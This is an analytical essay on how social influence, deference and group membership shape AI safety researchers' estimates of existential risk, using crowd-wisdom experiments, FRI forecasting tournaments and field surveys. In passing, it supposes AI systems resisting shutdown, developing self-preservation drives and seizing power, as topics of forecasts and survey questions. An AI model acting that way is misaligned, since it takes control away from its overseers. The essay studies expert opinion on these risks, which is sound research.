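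After each round, a group's members were told nothing about one another's answers to two of the questions, saw the group's average for another two, and saw everyone's individual answers for the last two. The questions assigned to each condition varied between groups. The students earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, and more for answers within 20% or 10%, but nothing for agreeing with one another.

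Students' estimates converged strongly when they saw others' answers and hardly at all when they didn't. The distance between the group's average and the truth did not fall significantly in any condition. (The researchers averaged the logarithms of the guesses because a few people guessed enormous numbers.) Students who had seen others' answers also became more confident than those who had not.

It doesn't follow that influence did the individual students any harm. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that links the three quantities, all in squared units:

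average individual error = collective error + diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the guesses. If it falls while the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Suppose the truth is 50 and three people guess 10, 20 and 60. Their mean is 30, so the collective error is 20 squared, or 400. The diversity is 467, which makes the average individual error 867. If each person moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 20, 25 and 45. The average individual error drops to 517, but the mean is still 30, and the truth now lies outside the range of guesses. An outsider seeing the new guesses would be more likely to rule out 50.

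Lorenz and colleagues found something similar in Zürich. They scored how central the truth was among each group's 12 guesses, from 0 if it fell outside their range to 6 if it was in the middle. Groups whose members saw others' answers scored about one point lower.

The students were anonymous and had no reason to please anyone, so they were probably deferring rather than conforming. Lorenz and colleagues describe this influence as mild and note that group pressure and respect for authority could add to it in real life.

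A footnote in their paper suggests that influence can begin before people have seen anyone else's guess. The students made their first guesses alone, but these seemed to vary less when the students were going to see one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people who knew their guesses would be shown to others felt uneasy about guessing far from the rest. If so, researchers who expect to discuss their p(doom) with colleagues may moderate it in advance. But the difference came mainly from the questions about crime, so it may be an artifact of those questions.

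### When influence makes a group more accurate

Other experimenters have found that groups can benefit from seeing one another's estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network (in which one person has far more connections than anyone else) or a control condition. According to *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, Northwestern University's summary of the experiment, participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. The group estimates became more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

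DeGroot's model predicts the harm in centralised networks, since one person's mistake gets a large weight in everyone's final answer. The improvement in decentralised networks needs a further explanation, because the mean doesn't change if everyone moves towards it by the same fraction. The mean can improve if the people closest to the truth move least. In the example above, if the person who guessed 60 doesn't move and the other two move halfway to the mean, the guesses become 20, 25 and 60. Their mean rises from 30 to 35, closer to the true 50.

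Nobody can check whether the researchers who never adjust their p(doom) are better informed or just stubborn, because the true risk from AI is unknown. In an experiment about calories, the organisers can compare people's estimates with the correct answer.

Individuals often gain more accuracy than groups do. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes a task in which participants in groups of six guessed a proportion three times. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and to 9.8 after the second.

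These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces an earlier experiment's results in a mathematical model, and argues that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was to begin with. Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and reached the compatible conclusion that the shape of the network alone doesn't determine the effect. If most people start out wrong in the same direction, they will tend to gather around the wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that such a group can seem to have reached agreement on a value that is far from the truth.

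*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people change their estimates substantially more when they see a group's average than when they see a list of individual estimates. An average hides how much the others disagree, which perhaps makes it look more authoritative. A safety researcher who hears only that the field's median is 25% may therefore change their own estimate more than one who sees all 59 answers from the 2026 survey.

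The type of average people see can also matter. The Zürich students saw the arithmetic mean, which was usually much higher than most of their guesses because a few were huge. For the question about murders, for example, the mean of the first guesses was 838, the median was 170 and the correct answer was 198. Typical guesses were slightly too low, so the inflated mean happened to pull them in the right direction. Responses to p(doom) surveys are skewed in the same way. In 2026 the mean was 34% and the median 25%, so publicising the mean would pull more than half of the respondents upwards.

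These experiments all suggest that seeing others' numbers narrows the spread, at least among strangers with no strong opinions on the questions. But people who care about existential risk often do have strong opinions about it.

### Four months of debate about extinction

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how discussion affects forecasts about threats to humanity. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 studied long-run risks, while the others worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate. Participants wrote down their reasons, discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only in the later stages.

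FRI gave participants several reasons to listen to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes rewards for arguments that persuaded other participants, for accurate forecasts of nearer events, and for correctly guessing what others would predict, which required finding out what they thought.

By the end, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a difference of about a factor of eight in odds. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

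Estimates differed more within the groups than between them. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' estimates were closer together, apart from two very low ones. The 15 people who studied existential risks in general agreed the most, but their estimates still differed by one or two orders of magnitude. They are probably the group most like AI safety researchers, but a group of 15 would tend to have a narrower range than one of 89 anyway.

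Before the tournament, FRI had expected discussion to bring the estimates together. Morris reports that on the questions where people disagreed most, including extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Estimates converged very little within teams either, even among the most active participants. In May 2023, a few months after the tournament, FRI went back to some of the forecasters, and most still didn't want to change their estimates.

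Lorenz and colleagues would have expected the opposite, since they presumed that people would conform even more on questions with no established answer. But they also found that social influence had weaker effects when people were confident in their answers. Someone who has spent years arguing that AI is dangerous, or who has a record of winning forecasting tournaments by discounting dramatic predictions, has more reason to stick to their estimate than a student who has no idea how many murders there are in Switzerland.

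The lack of movement doesn't show that the participants had reasoned independently. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. That list may have influenced the participants' estimates before the discussion began.

### Why so few people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically, as ideal reasoners would. Aumann's theorem would then suggest at least some movement. They find it less puzzling if people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

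The same worried participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. People can only conform to what they think others believe. A researcher who thinks her colleagues say 30%, when they really say 10%, might raise her own estimate to 30% to fit in and end up further from the group. Estimates across a field could stay spread out partly because each member is trying to match a different imagined consensus.

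Participants had more ordinary explanations. One recalled that by the time the two sides met, people had been working for months and had lost energy, and wondered whether strong team loyalties had also made them stubborn. Another estimated that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality, but who came to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. McCluskey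 expected that this person had similar doubts that they never got to discuss.

If these accounts are typical, the tournament was a fairly weak test of whether good arguments can change people's minds, and a better test of whether seeing other people's estimates can. Someone who skipped the arguments could still have seen that other clever people gave very different estimates and moved their own towards them, as the students in Zürich did.

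It is hard to say whether the participants should have deferred more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 tournament questions that have since been settled. Both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave a 21.4% chance to the result that occurred on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. The experts also gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability to the actual results on two other tests, one of general knowledge and one of reading long passages.

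Among the experts, FRI found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on near-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. So the record gives neither side much reason to adopt the other's p(doom), even though it looks like a reason to trust the experts about AI.

Some readers changed their estimates more than the participants had. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before reading the results. He then lowered it to between 20% and 25%, openly deferring to the many experts and skilled forecasters who disagreed, although the sceptics' arguments he had heard about did not impress him. He treated 5% as the highest figure the tournament could justify, so in log odds he moved between about a sixth and a third of the way to that figure.

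### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out whether the tournament's methods had caused the stalemate. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. FRI found them through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

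Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse of the population or economy that lasts at least a million years. A future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI systems would not have counted.

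| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Median of the sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds, and the concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. The debate did not cause all of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

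Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. FRI took this, together with the hours people had put in, as moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to misunderstanding or lack of effort. This makes the result more informative than the tournament's, though only 22 people took part and FRI had chosen them because they disagreed.

FRI also asked them to look for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models and later became METR, would find before 2030 that an AI system could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. For a typical pair of participants, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

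Learning the answer to a question can be expected to bring a sceptic and a concerned person closer together only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Before people learn an answer, their present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Otherwise they should change it now. So if the two people agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between their estimates stays the same, whatever the answer would mean to each of them. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions while disagreeing sharply about extinction.

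Much of the disagreement was about how to think about such a future. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theoretical argument were useful for forecasting. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The two groups also disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

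The two groups came much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. The median sceptic then gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%, a factor of only about 1.6 in odds. The sceptics were apparently more worried about AI than their 0.12% estimate suggests. Much of the disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong and whether they would end in extinction or collapse.

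### Whose changes of mind count

FRI also found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030.

FRI offers two explanations. One is normative influence, in which people follow their social or intellectual peers because they are peers. The other, which FRI considers more likely, is informational influence. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened, and whatever convinced them might convince you too.

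Only normative influence is conformity. Experimenters could separate it from informational influence by telling participants why their peers had changed their estimates. Suppose a researcher hears that her colleagues have all doubled their estimates because of an argument she has already examined and rejected. If she had been treating their views as a sign of new evidence, she should change her estimate much less than she would if the reason were unknown. If she changes it just as much, she is probably following the group.

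The finding fits the bounded-confidence model better than DeGroot's. After weeks of discussion with people who disagreed with them, participants had barely changed their estimates, yet they expected to change them if people like them did. If everyone in a field responded this way, influence could be strong within groups and almost absent between them. But the participants were predicting their own reactions, which people are often bad at. The tournament also gives some reason for doubt, because its superforecasters had a lot in common and discussed the questions for months, yet their estimates still covered 11 orders of magnitude.

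The tournament was also temporary, and its participants, unlike many AI safety researchers, did not depend on one another for jobs, grants or friendship. Their stubbornness shows that people can hear opposing estimates for months without giving way, but it is weaker evidence about people who would have to disagree with their employer or closest friends.

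## Whether the estimates form camps

If AI safety researchers listen mainly to the people they work with, their estimates should differ more between organisations than within them. Readers can check this against the 2021 survey, because Bensinger published the anonymised answers and 27 of the 44 respondents named their employer.

### What would show a camp

The most visible sign of camps would be more than one peak in the distribution of estimates, but camps don't always produce separate peaks. If two equally large groups each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the combined distribution has two peaks only when the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Groups of unequal size have to be even further apart. Two camps averaging 20% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 12 points, would look like a single group.

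Peaks can also appear where there are no camps, because people like round numbers and may answer 50% when they feel they have no idea.

A better test is whether knowing someone's group helps to predict their estimate. The variance of all the estimates is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

With two groups, the second part equals q(1 − q)d², where q is the fraction of people in one group and d is the distance between the groups' averages. If this part is a large share of the total, group membership predicts estimates well. That share was 91% in the bounded-confidence example, where seven researchers settled into two groups.

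Members of a camp should also share reasons for their estimates. Two people might both say 70% but agree on little else, because one expects AI systems to seize power and the other expects a war.

### MIRI and everyone else in 2021

Here are the answers to the 2021 question about too little technical safety research, by employer.

| Employer | Respondents | Average | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation, in points |
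|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 26% and 98% | 28 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 10% and 68% | 29 |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 8% and 50% | 15 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 5% and 25% | 7 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 1.9% and 25% | 8 |

The 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 18.7%, and the middle two of them answered 10% and 15%. So d, the difference between the group averages, is 51.3 points, and q, the share who worked at MIRI, is 5/27. The variance is about 397 between the groups (a standard deviation of about 20 points) and about 355 within them (19 points). Whether someone worked at MIRI accounts for 53% of the variance among these 27 people, or 51% if the estimates are converted to log odds.

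The gap did not surprise people who knew the field. Before the results came out, the commenter who tried to predict them guessed an average of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else. Both guesses were too low, but they differ by a factor of nine in odds, close to the factor of ten between the real averages.

On the survey's other question, about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the two groups don't overlap. The lowest answer from MIRI was 66%, and the highest from the other 22 people was 63%. Assigning the five MIRI labels to these 27 people at random would match the five highest answers about once in 80,000 tries.

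So chance can't explain the difference between these respondents, but five people may not be typical of MIRI. Bensinger had contacted 17 people there. If the other 12 had the same average estimate as people elsewhere, the average for all 17 would be only about 34%.

Some MIRI staff may also be among the 17 respondents who named no employer. Five of those 17 answered 60% or more to the question about technical research. Among everyone who gave a single number, working at MIRI accounts for only 27% of the variance if none of the 17 worked there, but 67% if the five with high estimates all did.

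The MIRI respondents also disagreed with one another more than the other 22 did. The standard deviation of their answers was 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for the others, or 1.9 compared with 1.0 in log odds. Their answers varied less on whether AI systems would fail to do what their deployers intended, ranging from 66% to 98%, though the odds implied by the lowest and highest answers still differ by a factor of 25. They seem to have agreed that this kind of failure was likely but disagreed about whether an enormous research effort would prevent it.

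Only two of the five explained why they expected things to go badly. The one who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons: developers might implement a solution poorly, safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or the problem might have no solution. The one who answered 98% and 96% thought there was a large chance that the deployers wouldn't care what their systems did. Someone at Open Philanthropy who answered 20% and 50% had a concern similar to the one about poor implementation, that deployment matters a lot and isn't part of technical research. These few answers suggest that reasons don't divide neatly by employer.

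Outside MIRI, a respondent's employer predicts very little about their answers. Differences between the other four employers account for 19% of the variance in their 22 respondents' answers about technical research. Randomly sorting the same people into four groups of the same sizes would give 14% on average. The 2021 answers therefore support the view that the field has one distinctive group and a large remainder, but not that it is divided into several camps by employer.

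The one possible exception is FHI. Five of its ten respondents answered exactly 10%, compared with five of the 33 other people who gave a single number. Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, had published an estimate of about 10% the year before, and the number may have spread from him to his colleagues or from them to him. The cluster could also be a coincidence, since a search through a small dataset will usually turn up a few.

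### The second group of answers in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 survey noticed a second cluster of answers at 50% and above, apart from the main one in the twenties. The 2021 answers about technical research have a similar shape. Of the 43 people who gave a single number, 30 answered below 30%, 11 answered 50% or more, and only two were in between. But eight of the same people gave answers from 30% to 49% to the question about AI systems' behaviour, so the gap is weak evidence of separate camps.

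The 2026 cluster may not need a special explanation either. Nine of the 59 respondents gave estimates of 70% or more. A single bell curve in log odds, fitted to the middle half of the answers, would put five or six people in that range, and random samples of 59 from that curve would include nine or more about one time in ten.

The organisers compared respondents by when they expected AGI. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variance in the estimates. Timelines mattered more for priorities. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while people who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

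### Two outlooks among AI experts

Field reports a clearer division than either survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom replied, and concluded that AI experts cluster into two outlooks. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and tends to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

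Field inferred these outlooks from correlations between answers, and counted even a correlation of 0.25 as a link. But the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along one line from relaxed to worried. On the four statements about tools, off switches, overstated risks and self-preservation, the average answers were between 2.8 and 3.4 out of 5, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.3. The standard deviation would have been about 2 if the experts had split into two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale, so most of them seem to have been somewhere in the middle.

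Because only about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, the two outlooks mostly describe how the field differs from outsiders. Even that difference is much larger on some statements than on others. Safety researchers agreed much less than academics that people can always turn AI systems off, averaging 1.29 compared with 2.93. But they agreed only slightly more that self-preservation drives will emerge, averaging 3.71 compared with 3.35, which is a small difference for so few people.

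Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Field takes this as a sign that their worldviews are robust, although reading one short text is a weak test of whether people can change their minds.

### The camps that insiders name

People in the field often describe it as divided, usually by strategy or intellectual background. The commenter who listed five clusters outside the one that dominated the 2026 summit said that the Anthropic cluster is more positive about racing to build AI, but did not claim that its members share a coherent worldview. For each of the other four clusters, the commenter suggested who probably disagrees most with the summit's consensus, naming Yudkowsky as one of two people for MIRI and Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning.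 Both appear on published lists with estimates above 80%, so two of the five clusters have a very pessimistic critic of the consensus.

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a growing split between people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who don't want to race at all. The first group typically argues that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so their own company or country should build it first. Members of both groups had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and someone who puts that risk at 30% could belong to either group.

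Some readers objected to Tegmark's title. One saw confused people in a complex domain who happened to disagree about one policy and could still change their minds, rather than two groups. This reader worried that asking people to pick a side would help create two groups.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson met a similar objection when he divided the field into "Orthodox" and "Reform" wings. The Reform wing puts more weight on human misuse of AI and on learning from existing systems. A commenter on *Benefits/Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing* thought the split would teach outsiders that the field has more than one camp, but expected insiders to notice that they agree with each side on some points.

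One popular division matches the 2021 numbers fairly well. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces AI safety to two main lines. One runs through Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the online forum where he published much of his work. The other runs through Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, many of whose core ideas came from philosophers in Oxford. In 2021, the 14 respondents from Open Philanthropy and Oxford's FHI averaged 18%, while the five from MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, averaged 70%. The historical split may partly explain this difference in estimates, though nobody chose respondents to represent either line.

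Critics outside the field are more inclined to see a single group. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, but say it has a central figure, Yudkowsky. They have a stake in how people see their own critics, who have told them that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. Most researchers had not adopted Yudkowsky's level of pessimism in 2021, when 30 of 43 people answered below 30%, though he may well be central in the sense that everyone has read him or argued with him.

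The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* show the field without MIRI, because none of the MIRI staff the interviewer approached were available. Many of the 17 respondents criticised MIRI, but they evidently did not form a second camp with shared reasons. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it.

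### The 2022 dispute about near-certain doom

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post about MIRI's supposed new strategy, "Death with Dignity", in which he treated humanity's survival as almost impossible. Soon afterwards Yitz, who had been in the online rationalist community around LessWrong for a few months, wrote *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky* (2022). In the comments, two people argued about who actually believed that doom was nearly certain.

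One commenter saw a cluster around MIRI and Yudkowsky whose members put the chance of success at around 1%. This commenter believed that a lot of deference sustained the cluster. A second commenter replied that many people at Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere also gave very high probabilities of doom, and that the views didn't follow organisational boundaries. The second commenter guessed that about 35% of people working full-time on AI alignment because of existential risk would put the probability of doom above 80%.

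The first commenter offered to bet at 2 to 1 that the share was lower. A similar offer to Bensinger had led to his 2021 survey, and the commenter would have won that bet too. Bensinger then joined the discussion and reported that three of 27 technical safety researchers (11%) had given more than 80% to at least one of his two questions. If the true share had been 35%, a random sample of 27 would have contained three or fewer such people only about one time in 200.

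The survey was a year old by then, and the first commenter thought that a "recent wave of doomism" had probably influenced some respondents since it was taken. But the 35% still looks too high. In 2026, only 15% of the summit's respondents gave an estimate of even 70% or more, although MIRI may have been underrepresented there.

It is harder to say where the most pessimistic people worked. Five people in the 2021 survey, including strategy researchers and others, answered above 80% on either question. Two worked at MIRI and three named no employer. None of the six OpenAI respondents answered above 30%, which counts against the second commenter's claim, but Bensinger had not approached Redwood. The answers are consistent with a cluster centred on MIRI, though most of its members may have worked elsewhere.

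They also can't show whether deference held the cluster together. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it played a large part. "Death with Dignity" contained no substantial arguments, and its critic could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much impact. This is a reasonable inference about why people paid attention to the post, but weaker evidence about their estimates, since people can read, share and even be upset by a post without changing their view of the risk.

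Yitz showed both deference and resistance to it. Yitz wrote that it seems wise to be concerned when people smarter than you get scared, even if you don't fully understand the danger. But Yitz also warned against getting swept up in the crowd, listed nine assumptions that the pessimists seemed to need, and asked for arguments. After a long reply from another user, Yitz accepted four of the nine and mostly agreed with two more, but still didn't understand why people felt so hopeless. Yudkowsky then left a blunt comment that several readers found rude. Yitz called the criticism fair, but kept asking why Yudkowsky was so sure that alignment research would fail.

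Moderates have also been accused of conformity. In a later forum discussion, a commenter critical of moderates said that "AGI in 2050, 5% risk" had once let people sound reasonable and feel comfortable at gatherings of AI company staff and the Open Philanthropy crowd. On this account, people come to look extreme because they follow the evidence rather than their friends.

In the 2021 answers, respondents within each of Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and FHI gave estimates closer to one another's than the MIRI respondents did, in both percentage points and log odds. This would support this second charge better than the first if closeness were a reliable sign of conformity. But the groups are tiny, and colleagues can give similar estimates for reasons unrelated to pressure.

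### Why members of a camp might agree

MIRI's high average could have arisen in at least four ways. It might have hired people who were already very worried. Its staff might have seen evidence that outsiders hadn't. They might have started from the same premises, such as that people are unlikely to solve a problem at the first attempt if nobody has practised on it. Or they might have moved towards one another's estimates only because their colleagues held them. These explanations imply different patterns in the estimates of people who join the group and later leave.

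| Cause | Estimate before joining | Change after joining | Change after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring by belief | Already close to the group's | Little | Little |
| Common evidence | May be far from the group's | Moves as the person learns the evidence | Little, since the person still has the evidence |
| Shared premises | Close, if the person already holds the premises | Little, unless the premises change | Little, unless the premises change |
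| Conformity | May be far from the group's | Moves towards colleagues' estimates, with or without new reasons | Drifts towards the next group's |

Hiring alone could have produced an average as high as MIRI's. Among the 2021 respondents who did not say they worked there, seven answered 50% or more to the question about technical research, and those seven averaged 69%, though some of them may have worked at MIRI without saying so. An employer who recruited only people like them would have had about the same average as MIRI, even if colleagues had no influence on each other's estimates. People who want to work at an organisation known for its pessimism are also likely to be pessimists already.

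People also sort themselves into camps by leaving groups. The person who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum no longer identified much as an effective altruist, because most of the movement's money and influence seemed to be on the side of racing. They had yet to see a good argument that the risk from AGI is low. When someone like this leaves, the average estimate among those who remain falls, even though none of them has changed their mind.

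The weakest of the four explanations is probably that one camp has evidence the other lacks. Researchers publish most of their arguments about AI risk, and in FRI's eight-week project sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's case well while remaining about 200-fold apart in odds. Premises shared within each camp fit that result better, since people can know the same arguments and still start from different premises. This would also explain how the MIRI respondents could agree that AI systems would probably not do what their deployers intended, yet give answers from 26% to 98% on the question about technical research.

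Some evidence points to pressure to conform, but more in what people do than in what they estimate. The co-founder of one AI start-up reported that a prominent member of the effective altruism community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for founding it. He also said that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in that community. Another member replied that the attack was unreasonable. People who fear this kind of reaction have a reason to avoid certain jobs and keep quiet about certain policies, but a private estimate of 5% or 50% would be much less likely to provoke it.

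For MIRI, shared premises and hiring by belief therefore seem the most likely main causes. Conformity may also have contributed, but a single survey can't show how much because it doesn't record what people believed earlier.

Better data would be fairly easy to collect. An organisation could ask new recruits for private estimates before they start and again a year later, and do the same with applicants who narrowly missed out. Suppose the recruits' estimates rise from 40% to 60% while the unsuccessful applicants' rise from 40% to 45%. Public events could explain five points of the recruits' rise, but the other 15 would come from working there. To separate conformity from evidence, the organisation could show some recruits only their colleagues' numbers and others only their colleagues' reasons. If recruits who had already read the arguments changed their estimates after seeing only the numbers,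 they would be deferring or conforming.

The three surveys of the field fall far short of this, and Bensinger described his as a one-off. Two respondents did comment on their own estimates over time. One, who worked at OpenAI and had been in the field for about six years, noticed that their numbers had hardly changed in the last two, which seemed to them a reason to look for something that might change them. The other suspected that one of their answers was anchored on "things I said a year or two ago". These two people seem to have been influenced most by their own earlier estimates.

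## Deference and borrowed numbers

In June 2024, while taking questions from METR, Geoffrey Hinton gave two different estimates of the existential risk from AI in the same answer. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on neural networks, said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that allowed for "the opinions of everybody I know".

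Hinton's higher figure is his independent impression, and the lower one is his all-things-considered view. He is better known for building AI than for safety research, but hardly anyone else has stated both so clearly. Going from 50% to between 10% and 20% divides the odds by between four and nine, a shift of 1.4 to 2.2 in log odds. The shift is larger if his own figure is well above 50%. The lower and upper quartiles of the 2026 survey are 1.8 apart in log odds, so deference alone can move a person's estimate by about as much as the gap between them.

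### Which of Hinton's figures people repeat

People who repeat Hinton's estimate tend to pick one of his two figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives only the 10% to 20%, beside figures from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives only the figure above 50%, labelled as a personal estimate. Both report him accurately, but Hinton looks like a moderate in the first and a pessimist in the second.

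The lower figure is also hard to count as an independent opinion. According to Fortune, Hinton has said that he happens to agree with Musk on 10% to 20%, and that the range is a "wild guess". Because Hinton had already taken other people's views into account, the match is weak evidence that he and Musk reached the same number independently.

In September 2026, Hubinger said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. A BBC presenter then asked Hinton whether he also put the risk above 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Hinton said nobody knows how to estimate it, but 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Listing 10% within a decade as Hinton's own forecast would therefore probably count Hubinger's opinion twice.

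Hinton may not mean the number as a forecast. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it had no basis in science or research. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese column about a Guardian interview, reports Hinton's reply that he isn't predicting anything and only wants people to understand that the danger is real and serious. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. If he chooses the figure partly for its effect on listeners, they can infer less from it about what he believes.

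### How an average can count one opinion several times

Suppose five researchers each estimate the risk independently. One is prominent, and the other four respect her enough to report the midpoint between her estimate and their own.

| Researcher | Independent impression | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent researcher | 10% | 10% |
| Colleague A | 40% | 25% |
| Colleague B | 50% | 30% |
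| Colleague C | 60% | 35% |
| Colleague D | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 46% | 28% |

In an average of the five reported estimates, the prominent researcher's view counts for three fifths of the result, not the one fifth it appears to, because she supplies all of her own answer and half of each of the other four. Each colleague's own view counts for only a tenth. If the errors in the five people's own views are unrelated and equally large, this average is about as reliable as the average of two and a half separate opinions.

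The standard deviation has also halved, from about 21 percentage points to 10. An outsider would see five experts who roughly agree that the risk is below 50%, although three of them put it at 50% or more when reasoning alone.

The four colleagues may have been right to defer. The mistake comes afterwards, when somebody treats the five estimates as separate opinions.

If all five had instead moved halfway to the group's mean, the average would have stayed at 46%, but the estimates would still have suggested more agreement than there was in the reasoning behind them.

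One critic of p(doom) asks anyone averaging estimates to record his as 100%, because he fails every time he tries to tell a detailed story in which superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough. He doesn't believe that figure, since nothing about the future is certain, and his estimate is much lower once he allows for his own ignorance. But he wants whoever does the averaging to make that allowance once for the whole group, instead of each member making it beforehand.

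The drawback of independent impressions is that they can be numbers nobody would act on, and their average may be badly wrong if everyone has the same blind spot. The adjustment made to an impression can also be the shakiest part of an estimate. Another forum writer split the case for doom into 11 claims and multiplied their probabilities to get 37.5%, which felt far too high to him. He lowered it to 3.38% to account for biases and missing factors, dividing the odds by about 17. A year later he decided that this way of adjusting had been completely wrong, and his new estimate was about 17%.

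### Whom people say they defer to

Sam Clarke, one of the organisers of the 2020 survey, was worried about double counting in discussions of AI timelines (estimates of when advanced AI will arrive). In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he suspects that only a small fraction of the people who report timelines have worked out a view for themselves. If others treat these reports as independent, what looks like the knowledge of a whole community might come from the same ten or so people.

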